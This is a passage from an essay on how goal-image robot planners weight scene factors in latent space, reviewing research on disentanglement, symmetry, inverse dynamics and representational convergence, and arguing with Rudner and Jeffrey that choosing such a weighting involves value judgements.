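The same group can have other decompositions. Take only the object's horizontal position x and its colour c, with 12 steps each. The obvious decomposition is into moves and recolourings, but we can also use moves and "slides", where a slide shifts the object one step to the right and its colour one step around the wheel. A recolouring is then a slide followed by a move one step to the left. A latent with the coordinates x − c and c is disentangled relative to this second decomposition, because a move changes only x − c and a slide changes only c.

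If the goal is an object at position 3 with colour 3, the two latents rank these outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Squared distance using x and c | Squared distance using x − c and c |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3, colour 5 | 0² + 2² = 4 | 2² + 2² = 8 |
| Position 5, colour 5 | 2² + 2² = 8 | 0² + 2² = 4 |

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some decompositions mix position and colour. They call the unmixed one "natural", assume that the structure of the world determines it, and leave finding it to future work.

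One factual test that helps to narrow the options is whether factors commute, meaning that the order of the changes makes no difference. Qiu (2022), in *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, proved that distinct factors can serve as separate coordinates, at least for small changes, if and only if they commute. Dimming the light and shifting a mug across a picture commute, but shifting the mug and rotating it around the picture's centre do not. If the mug starts 2 units to the right of the centre, a quarter turn anticlockwise followed by a shift of 1 unit to the right leaves it 1 unit to the right of the centre and 2 units above it. In the opposite order, it ends 3 units directly above the centre.

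Rotations in three dimensions don't commute, so Higgins and colleagues conclude that a disentangled latent must keep an object's whole orientation in one part. But someone laying a table wants a mug upright and doesn't care where the handle points. Whether the mug is upright and where its handle points are both part of its orientation, so this person needs a reason other than the test to separate them.

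Moves and slides commute with each other, so the test can't rule out the mixed decomposition. Qiu calls the choice between coordinate systems "arbitrary" and leaves their meaning to the observer.

### Which symmetries, and whose?

Still images cannot show how a world's symmetries act. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that two worlds can produce the same unordered images even when the same symmetries act differently in each. In one world, a button might turn an object from red to green to blue and back to red, while in another it goes from red to blue to green. With a fourth colour, the order would also determine which colours are one step apart and which are two. A learner therefore needs records of an image, an action and the next image. The researchers add that it remains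 unclear how to discover a world's symmetries, and suggest using the agent's actions in their place.

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to separate factors without actions or labels, but each factor must have a special kind of curvature. On a globe, for example, if we carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the ground, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. Three-dimensional rotations have this property, but positions on a flat table don't. The method also needs the true distances between neighbouring images. A goal-image planner lacks a distance between images, so using the method there assumes much of what we wanted to find out.

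In current robotics, people usually specify the symmetries. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a system the group of rotations in a plane, and the system learns how each rotation should change the camera image and the robot's command together. Using what it had learned raised average success on four simulated tasks from 80.5% to 85.1%. The paper's definition of a symmetry requires the reward to stay the same when the situation and the action change together. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) also requires this, and notes that many symmetries hold only in some places. The direction a mug's handle points may make no difference in the middle of a table, but beside a wall the handle may block the mug's path.

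If symmetries must preserve the reward, they already depend on what somebody wants. Turning the mug so its handle points another way is a symmetry for the person laying the table, but not for the photographer who has to match a catalogue picture. We could avoid this by defining symmetries by physics alone. A white mug and a blue one respond to a push in the same way, so changing the colour would count as a symmetry of the mug's motion, but that gives the photographer no reason to accept a blue one.

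Higgins and colleagues don't use symmetry to decide which factors to ignore either. Like *Representation Learning*, they recommend keeping as much information as possible when a latent has to serve many tasks.

The definition excludes some changes that people care about, such as a mug breaking, because every change in a group can be undone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends the definition to irreversible actions. Its framework describes the world from the agent's perspective and leaves out any part that the agent can never come into contact with.

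### Keeping what the robot can control

The idea that an agent should represent what its actions affect has become a practical training method. In June 2026, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder with inverse dynamics, which means working out an action from the images before and after it. A small network receives the latents of two successive images and guesses what the robot did in between. Training reduces

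(error in predicting the next latent) + λ × (error in guessing the action)

where λ sets how much the second error counts. If the encoder gave every image the same latent, the network could only make the same guess each time. The encoder therefore has to keep whatever reveals the action.

In a simple test, each action moved a coloured dot on a white background. The latent had 64 coordinates, but almost all its variation lay in two directions, which matched the dot's horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out of the latent. The second dot's position didn't help the network infer the action, and including it would have made the next latent harder to predict.

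Another test shows how much depends on the list of actions. A triangle moved and turned at random, and the researchers varied only which of these changes the model received as actions. They then trained a separate network to redraw the triangle from its latent:

- With no actions, the latent held no useful information about the triangle.
- With the movements as actions, the drawing was a round blur in the right place, because the encoder had dropped the triangle's orientation.
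- With the movements and turns as actions, the drawing showed a sharp triangle that pointed the right way.

The triangle behaved the same way in all three cases, so the selected factors depend on the agent as well as the scene. For example, a robot that can turn mugs may learn to represent where the handle points, while one that can only push them may not.

This is a good bias for many control problems. In a simulated task where an arm moves a cube, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the same network using LeWorldModel's bell-shaped target. The two did about equally well on three other tasks. Guessing actions was also associated with better planning in the normalizing-flow study.

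But success can depend on factors that an agent controls only indirectly. In Push-T, the agent can turn the block only by pushing it with the disk. Ivashkov and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from the latents, where 1 is perfect. For the disk's position, inverse dynamics scored 0.99 and the bell-shaped target 0.95. For the block's orientation, which must be right for a trial to succeed, inverse dynamics scored 0.66 and the bell-shaped target 0.93. A more flexible formula raised the orientation scores to 0.88 and 0.99, so the encoder had kept much of the information in a less accessible form.

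Inverse dynamics doesn't determine the weighting either. The researchers note that the encoder can rescale individual dimensions, and in the dot tests it spread its variation unevenly over the directions the agent controlled. They also had to choose λ for each task, with values ranging from 0.1 to 30. The value that worked best for moving between two rooms left a simulated arm performing little better than chance. They chose these values by comparing how often the planner succeeded, so the tasks' success criteria influenced the encoder even though its training used no rewards.

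### A child beside the table

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the latent's 192 coordinates into 128 for what the robot controls and 64 for everything else. Training rewards making the action easy to infer from the first part and penalises making it easy to infer from the second. The planner measures distance only in the first part.

To test this, the researchers added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the picture without covering the task. With two rectangles, Sensorimotor World Models succeeded in only 10% of trials with a simulated two-joint arm, while CF-JEPA succeeded in 48%. Without the rectangles, CF-JEPA reached 61% on this task and LeWorldModel reached 86%, so CF-JEPA's division lowers performance when there is little to ignore.

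On Push-T, CF-JEPA did better after training with the rectangles (87%) than without them (78%). Byrd and colleagues suggest that training forces the encoder to fill both parts of the latent, so when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, some useful information ends up in the part that the planner ignores. They found that the controllable part did reveal more about the block's position and angle after training with the rectangles. What counts as controllable in such a latent can therefore depend on what else the training pictures contain.

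In the kitchen, both methods tend to discard anything the robot did not move. They treat a person walking past much like the random dot or the sliding rectangles. If the robot never touched the lamp during training, the encoder may also discard the lamp's brightness, even if the robot could easily have pressed the switch.

A defender can say that ignoring these things is harmless, which is true in one kind of case. Let c stand for what the robot controls and u for everything else. If the true cost of an outcome is A(c) + B(u), and no action affects u, then B(u) adds the same amount to every plan, so leaving it out cannot change which plan is best. For example, a robot that can't affect the weather can ignore the clouds in its goal image without choosing a worse plan.

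The argument fails if the importance of c depends on u. For example, the robot may have to set down a mug of hot tea while a child sits at the table. One plan leaves the mug 1 centimetre from its pictured place, beside the child's elbow. Another leaves it 5 centimetres from that place, out of the child's reach. If the latent omits the child, the robot compares only the squared position errors, 1 and 25, and chooses the first plan. The robot controls how far the tea is from the child, even though it doesn't control where the child sits.

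Byrd and colleagues assume that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, so they say that a person working next to the robot would require an extended model. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable if the later tasks concern only the same actions and what they affect. But people's goals often concern things that a robot should avoid disturbing, and good training recordings may rarely show those things being disturbed.

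Inverse dynamics can also keep too much information. The robot's own arm is the easiest thing for it to control, so training encourages the encoder to record the arm precisely, even though the person laying the table doesn't mind where it ends up.

Once engineers have chosen the robot's body, list of actions and training recordings, inverse dynamics can identify, without labels, which factors the robot can control. It may be pointless to ask a robot for something it can't affect, but someone still has to decide which of the many things it can affect should match the photograph.

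### Information that many parts share

The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that some factors are so prominent in the world that any capable learner would find them, whatever its body or task. John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a mathematical version. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they asked when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to be functions of another's, if both make the same predictions about what they will observe.

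A biased coin illustrates their answer. Divide a long series of tosses into two batches. The coin's bias has two properties:

- Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.
- Once we know the bias, one batch tells us nothing more about the other.

Another learner may describe the coin in very different terms, but if its description accounts for everything the batches have in common, it must contain the bias, because the bias can be learned from each batch. Wentworth and Lorell use "natural latent" for a quantity that can be learned from each batch and accounts for everything the batches have in common. They proved that natural latents can be translated between learners, and that this holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. They also showed that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

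This is a good reason to expect some shared concepts, and nobody has to say which concepts are important. But we have to divide the system into parts. If the parts are patches of one photograph, the brightness of the light is a strong candidate because we can estimate it from almost any patch, while the direction of the handle shows in only a few. If the parts are successive frames of a video, the handle's direction may show in every frame, so it becomes a good candidate too.

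A feature that is easy to find in many places isn't necessarily important, and an important one may be hard to find. The person laying the table doesn't care about the light, while a small crack that shows in only one patch may make the mug useless for tea. The guarantee also covers translation but not distance, so two learners that share a concept may still weight it differently.

### Do large models converge?

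In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, every photograph might eventually have one standard latent representation. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the hypothesis by measuring whether different models place the same items close together.

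Later studies agree that models converge to some extent but disagree about how far. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

Gröger and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Large models have many layers, and a researcher who compares them all and reports the best match will find some similarity by chance. The researcher can estimate how much by shuffling the items in one model and measuring the similarity again. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours after correcting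 for chance, but most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. The models did not show the same agreement about the distances between neighbours.

Two encoders can give a goal the same two nearest neighbours and still lead a planner to choose different outcomes. For example, the first encoder might put outcome P at distance 1 from the goal and outcome Q at distance 2, while the second puts P at 2 and Q at 1. A robot that chooses the nearest outcome would then choose P with the first encoder and Q with the second.

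The negative result about overall similarity may be overturned. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity when applied to the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the hypothesis on DINO-WM-type planners. They trained the same kind of predictor on each of seven frozen encoders, in five simulated environments, and compared the predictors' internal states. Predictors that used transformer encoders, the type of network in DINOv2, mostly became more similar in which situations they represented as neighbours. The one that used ResNet, an older design that processes images differently, remained dissimilar to the others. The similarity did not keep rising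 with longer training, and it was partly independent of how well the systems planned.

The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters between them. In a maze, the combined models reached 72% to 90% of their goals. In a task with a wall, success ranged from 0% to 64%, depending on the pair. The pairs that did well show that separately trained predictors can learn much the same thing about how a scene changes.

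However, these planners measure distance to the goal in the latents of the frozen encoders, not in the internal states that the study compared. Two predictors could make identical predictions about what a push will do while their planners rank the results differently by closeness to the picture.

Models could also agree because of what their makers have in common, such as similar network designs and collections of photographs. But even if every future model arrived at the same latent and the same distances because of the way the world is, the person laying the table and the catalogue photographer could still give their robots the same picture of a mug. Both robots would then rank the possible outcomes the same way, although their owners want different things.

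## Is the choice a value judgement, and whose?

The person laying the table and the catalogue photographer could agree on every fact about a kitchen and still need robots that measure distance from the goal image differently. Their case suggests an argument that no visual goal is value-free:

1. The encoder and the latent distance together determine which situations a robot treats as reaching its goal, and which failures it treats as worse than others.
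2. Images alone do not determine which encoder or latent distance the robot should use.
3. A scene's true factors, its natural properties and the limits of the robot's control do not determine how much each difference should count.
4. What makes one weighting right for a goal and another wrong is a view about what is good, important or wanted.
5. So the right encoder and latent distance for a goal image depend partly on a value judgement.

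The first premise describes how the planner works. The no-free-lunch theorems and the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement support the second. The mug and the lamp support the third, because even a robot that predicted both outcomes perfectly needed a weighting to rank them.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because most weightings can be explained without a value judgement. The light, for example, may count heavily because it changes every patch of the picture, or because it hardly varied in the recordings.

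Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values that cause a choice, values that motivate the person who makes it, and values that justify it. For example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company may vote for better care for the elderly to make money, but unequal access to care could still justify the vote. The fourth premise is about justification. The lamp's effect on every patch explains why the robot gives the light so much weight, but it gives the mug's owner no reason to want that weighting. An engineer can keep the default weighting without giving a reason, but this is harmless only if the resulting mistakes don't matter to anyone.

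### Predictions and goals

Goodman's jewellers also go beyond their evidence when they expect the next emerald to be green, and their choice doesn't seem to be a value judgement. If the next emerald is blue, they were wrong, whatever they wanted.

Suppose the goal image shows a white mug on a plate with its handle pointing left, but a robot places the mug with its handle pointing right. If the world model predicted that the handle would point left, the camera image shows that the prediction was wrong, and engineers can retrain the model. But no camera image can show whether a handle that points right is a failure. A photographer might reject the result while someone laying the table accepts it, though both see the same mug.

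*AI Biases as Asymmetries* similarly distinguishes biases that lead a system to misrepresent the world from biases that make it a poor guide to action. More observations can expose a misrepresentation, but we need to know what an action was for to tell whether the system guided it poorly.

People's reactions are observable too. The robot could predict whether the owner will accept the result, and a complaint would refute that prediction. An engineer can therefore study the owner's wishes without sharing them, but the evidence then consists of the owner's value judgements. The engineer also has to decide whose reactions to record, since the parent of a child at the table might object to a mug of hot tea that the owner is happy with.

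### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of science had a related debate in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements within their scientific work, not only when they choose what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the evidence must be stronger when a mistake would be more serious, so we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

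We can make this exact with the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If selling a poisonous batch would be 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, we should sell a batch only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If selling faulty buckles would be four times as bad as scrapping good ones, a probability above 80% that they are good is enough. We can get the probability p from the evidence, but not F and M, which measure how bad each mistake would be.

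Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. It is now called the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when we accept a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies it to machine learning and asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of self-interest and commercial pressure, could build a value-free algorithm. In one of her examples, as Sterkenburg describes it, we would accept a less accurate program for detecting people when it switches on an office light than when it helps a car avoid collisions.

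A goal-image robot also runs an inductive risk when it decides whether to stop, because it may misjudge the mug's position from its camera image. Rudner's argument applies to this decision, since it concerns how much evidence of success we need. The problem of weighting is about what counts as success, so it would remain even if the robot knew all the facts with certainty.

### Jeffrey's division of labour

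Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses. In his example, a physician wants to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet wants to vaccinate a pet monkey from the same batch of vaccine. If tests give a 99% probability that the batch contains no active virus, and the physician needs 99.9% while the vet needs only 95%, then the vet should use the batch and the physician should not.

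A scientist who makes one decision for everyone will fail either the physician, by accepting the hypothesis, or the vet, by rejecting it. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for people with less at stake. Jeffrey suggested that the scientist could instead report the probability and let each user weigh it against how bad each kind of mistake would be for them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the view looks nothing like ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities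 to them. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey was less confident than the usual reading suggests. Jeffrey wrote only that we "seem to have been driven to" this conclusion.

Johnson considers a similar, weaker claim about algorithms, that only the updating of probabilities from fixed evidence is value-free. She answers that algorithms limited to this would have very few uses, and that values may enter even there, because standards that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, can carry social assumptions. For example, US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. In Johnson's account, the researchers had treated men's metabolism as the standard case for the sake of simplicity. Twenty years later, it emerged that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the correct dose.

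Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements inevitably enter the design of real learning algorithms, but thinks some of Johnson's reasoning is too quick. He argues that if evidence cannot justify an inductive assumption, it doesn't follow that a value can, and that an engineer may adopt the assumption because it seems true. He also treats the loss function, the formula that scores a learner's mistakes, as part of stating the problem rather than part of learning from data.

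The argument about visual goals doesn't depend on who is right about this. The latent distance also scores mistakes, so it would be part of the problem statement even if every later step were value-free.

### An encoder that only describes

We can apply Jeffrey's idea to robots by letting the encoder describe the scene and leaving the cost to the user. Suppose each coordinate zᵢ follows one factor, and gᵢ is that factor's value in the goal image. The user chooses the weights wᵢ, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

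w₁(z₁ − g₁)² + w₂(z₂ − g₂)² + … + wₙ(zₙ − gₙ)²

The person laying the table would set the weight on the handle's direction to zero, and the photographer would raise it. Both could use the same encoder, just as the physician and the vet can use the same probability.

This is probably good engineering, but it concedes most of the argument. The goal now consists of the image, the encoder and the weights, rather than the latent alone, and the weights express what the user wants. The proposal preserves the idea that an encoder's description of a scene can be value-free, and it leaves the value judgement to the user.

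But even a description has to leave something out. A scientist can report a probability to as many decimal places as anyone needs, but an encoder with 192 coordinates cannot record every factor precisely. If its latents locate the mug only to within 3 centimetres, no choice of weights will help a user who needs to locate it to within 1 centimetre. So Rudner's objection has a counterpart here, because whoever builds the encoder must decide which errors in the description are small enough to accept.

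### Who writes the success criterion?

Hara and Suzuki tested what happens when engineers use the success criterion to decide what an encoder should describe. During LeWorldModel's training, they added a linear formula to predict the quantities in the task's criterion, such as a cube's position, from the latents. They penalised the encoder and the world model for the formula's errors. They discarded the formula after training, so the robot still planned with the ordinary latent distance.

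In four tasks where a robot moves objects, the best choice of quantities raised the success rate by 3.4 to 5.05 percentage points. Each comparison used one training run per condition, and five versions of the model for stacking cubes gained from 1.35 to 11.35 points.

Hara and Suzuki say that the success criterion, not the designer, determines what the encoder learns to record. But people write the criteria, and Hara and Suzuki wrote two of the study's five themselves, for stacking cubes and for putting a pod into a coffee machine. They rejected a 4-centimetre tolerance for the hand, under which 5.4% of the stacking trials and 22.4% of the coffee trials would have passed before the robot moved. With the 2-centimetre tolerance they chose, the figures were 1.7% and 9.0%.

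The table shows the effect that other tolerances for the hand would have had. The last column gives the gain from training the encoder on the positions of both the hand and the cubes.

| Tolerance for the hand | Success at stacking, ordinary training | Success with the coffee pod, ordinary training | Gain at stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.15 points |
| 2 cm | 30.1% | 34.1% | 5.05 points |
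| 3 cm | 48.3% | 49.0% | 4.80 points |
| 4 cm | 58.7% | 60.2% | 3.15 points |

Hara and Suzuki judged the same saved outcomes at each tolerance, so the robot's behaviour did not change. Yet its success rate at stacking cubes ranged from under 1% to nearly 59%. Their comparison between training methods depends less on the tolerance, since the gain at stacking is statistically significant at 2, 3 and 4 centimetres. They also fixed the tolerances before testing their method, so they did not choose them to make the result look better.

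They chose 2 centimetres to make a good experiment. In the coffee recordings, the pod always ends up in the machine, so its final position hardly distinguishes one goal image from another. If the pod's position were the only test, 24.6% of situations from other recordings would count as reaching a given goal. The condition on the hand reduces this to 4.7%. The condition is therefore useful for comparing planners, but someone who wants coffee cares about the pod and probably not about where the robot's hand stops.

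Criteria written by other people can have surprising weightings too. Under the Push-T criterion, a trial succeeds if the square root of the disk's squared error plus the block's squared error is below 20 units. The disk accounted for 86% of the sum of squares in the median trial, although the task is to push the block. When Hara and Suzuki trained the encoder on the block alone, success by this criterion barely changed.

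The stacking results also show how a description depends on the quantities chosen. In some trials the cube was already close enough to its goal and only the hand had to move, while in others the robot had to carry the cube.

| Quantities used in training | Change when only the hand had to move | Change when the robot had to carry the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | +5.9 points | −8.2 points |
| Cubes | −7.9 points | +6.8 points |
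| Hand and cubes | +9.1 points | +1.2 points |

Training on the hand alone reduced the typical error in reading the hand's position from 3.15 centimetres to 0.14. But the error for the lower cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 centimetres to 3.49. Describing one thing more precisely can therefore make the description of another worse. This doesn't always happen. Training on the cubes improved the readings of both the cubes and the hand.

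A better description doesn't guarantee better planning either. Using V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder, Hara and Suzuki trained the world model on the hand's position. The error in reading that position from the predicted latents fell from 1.18 centimetres to 0.58, but success at stacking also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4%. They could not explain the drop in success. Since the latents contained the hand's position, they tried two changes to the latent distance, one of which made that position count directly, but neither restored the earlier success rate. A user who wants a particular factor to count may therefore need more than an encoder that records it and a distance that gives it weight.

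### Scientific values, personal wants and ethics

Choosing a tolerance so that an experiment can distinguish between planners is a different kind of judgement from deciding how a kitchen should look. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) separates cognitive values, such as predictive power and efficient use of computing resources, from moral and political ones. Ratti argues that researchers have neglected how strongly cognitive values shape machine-learning systems.

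Engineers have to deliberate about these values in two ways. Ratti uses the term "value specification" for giving a vague value an exact meaning. "Economical" could refer to elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations or the number of passes through the data. Value choice means deciding what to do when values conflict, as when the data that best represent a population are also full of gaps. "Close to the goal image" also needs specification, since it could refer to the mug's position, its appearance or the time needed to finish the task.

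Ratti's discussion of a common accuracy score shows how a cognitive value can depend on practical ones. Suppose a program looks at a robot's work and approves the results that match the goal. Its precision P is the share of approved results that are real successes, and its recall R is the share of real successes that it approves. The score is

(1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Program A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and program B has the reverse. If β is 0.5, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.64. If β is 2, the scores swap. The right β depends on whether approving a failure is worse than rejecting a success. This may be a matter of convenience for a mug, but it is a moral question for a program that looks for tumours.

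Deng and Varzi (2019) argue in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* that people need to explain why a mathematical criterion is right for its context. One definition of fairness requires an algorithm to have the same false positive rate for two groups. In hiring, a false positive means an unsuitable person gets a job, which may do less harm than rejecting a suitable one. In predicting reoffending, a false positive can keep someone in jail by mistake, so a formula that suits hiring may be wrong for the courts. Similarly, though with less potential for harm, an encoder trained for a laboratory's coffee task may be wrong for a household.

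The claim about visual goals is broader than the usual debate about the value-free ideal because it covers every kind of want, including a preference for handles that point left. Someone could therefore accept the claim and still believe that most visual goals raise no moral or political question.

### Learning the cost from success

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by hand if the robot learns its goal cost from experience. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this by adding a small network, called an adapter, that changes the latents before the planner compares them. It learns from pairs of images along successful runs, and its training penalty for each pair is

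the larger of 0 and (m + cost of the later image − cost of the earlier image)

where m is a margin. If m is 0.1 and the adapter assigns a cost of 0.5 to the earlier image and 0.7 to the later one, the penalty is 0.3. The adapter can remove the penalty by making the later image cost at least 0.1 less than the earlier one.

Practice began close to each goal and gradually moved further away. In a maze where the ball must go round a wall, success rose from 82% to 96%. The adapter for the two-room world also transferred to layouts with the wall and doorway in new places, where the cost correctly ranked pairs of positions by true path length to the goal 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%.

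Nobody labelled the individual steps as progress, and the length of the path round a wall is a fact. So once we know what success is, evidence can settle much of the remaining cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos hope to help with tasks in which progress is hard to define, such as arranging scattered blocks into a shape. But their method needs a signal showing which runs succeeded, so someone still has to decide when the shape is good enough.

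A state closer to the goal can also be a worse place to stop. A mug balanced on the edge of a table may be one push from where the goal image shows it, while a mug in a cupboard is ten steps away. If the robot's battery runs out, most owners would prefer the mug to be in the cupboard.

### Learning similarity from people

Another way to choose a latent is to ask people which things are similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied whether this helps a machine learn what people approve of. They used written descriptions of actions instead of images. People rated the actions on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Both people and language models also judged how similar the actions were.

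In the main set-up, an agent had a fixed table of similarities between 50 actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on people's rating of its choice. It then used the similarities to predict the ratings of the other actions. In the simplest version, with one rated action, the agent multiplies that action's rating by its similarity to each other action. For example, if stealing sweets is rated −1 and its similarity to stealing a bicycle is 0.8, the agent predicts −0.8 for stealing a bicycle and avoids it. If the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts −0.1 and may try it.

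Agents learned the ratings faster and took fewer actions that people considered bad when their measure of similarity between actions was closer to people's. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like similarity as helpful but not sufficient. The agents still needed the ratings, because two actions can be similar in many respects without being equally good.

A robot could learn about goal images in the same way. If its owner rejects a white bowl on the plate, a latent based on human similarity judgements may help it avoid a white jug as well. But engineers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, and an average may not suit any individual.

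For example, suppose the person laying the table gives the handle's squared angle error a weight of 0, the photographer gives it 0.04, and both give the squared position error in centimetres a weight of 1. In one outcome, the mug is 2 centimetres out of place and the handle is exactly right. In another, the mug is exactly in place and the handle is 30 degrees off. The first has a penalty of 4 for both people, while the second has a penalty of 0 for the person laying the table and 36 for the photographer. If the robot uses the average weight, 0.02, the second outcome's penalty is 18, so it chooses the first. The person laying the table then gets a misplaced mug because of a handle angle they don't care about. Jeffrey's physician and vet had the same problem with a shared verdict.

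### Is the claim trivial?

It may seem trivial to say that designing a robot's goal involves values, since all design does. Sterkenburg, following Ward, accepts a version of this objection. If a choice is value-laden whenever values helped to cause it, then every choice in machine learning is value-laden, because someone first had to think the project was worth doing.

The claim about visual goals is stronger than this, as one of Sterkenburg's examples helps to show. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. They chose the problem partly for its practical value, and their images came from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office. Values therefore influenced the project, but whether a clearly written digit is a 7 doesn't depend on why anyone wanted to read it. A visual goal is different, because whether a mug with its handle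 turned matches the goal depends on why someone wants the mug there. Since the claim is about what makes the answer right, a single goal image whose encoder and distance were right on factual grounds alone would refute it.

A more serious objection is that, often, all reasonable weightings favour the same outcome. Suppose one outcome leaves the mug 1 centimetre out of place and the lamp's dial 3 units off, and another leaves the mug 20 centimetres out of place and the dial 2 units off. If the errors are squared and given weights w for the mug and v for the dial, the penalties are w + 9v and 400w + 4v. The first outcome is better unless v is more than about 80 times w. For most owners, an engineer doesn't need to ask for exact weights before choosing the first outcome.

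In practice, this means a rough idea of what people want is enough for many tasks. But agreement about values doesn't remove them from the decision. Almost everyone agrees that a lethal dose of poison in a medicine is worse than a faulty belt buckle, and Rudner's argument still relies on that judgement. What counts as "reasonable" also depends on the purpose. A lamp manufacturer who uses the mug only as a prop might reasonably weight the light a thousand times more heavily than the mug and prefer the second outcome.
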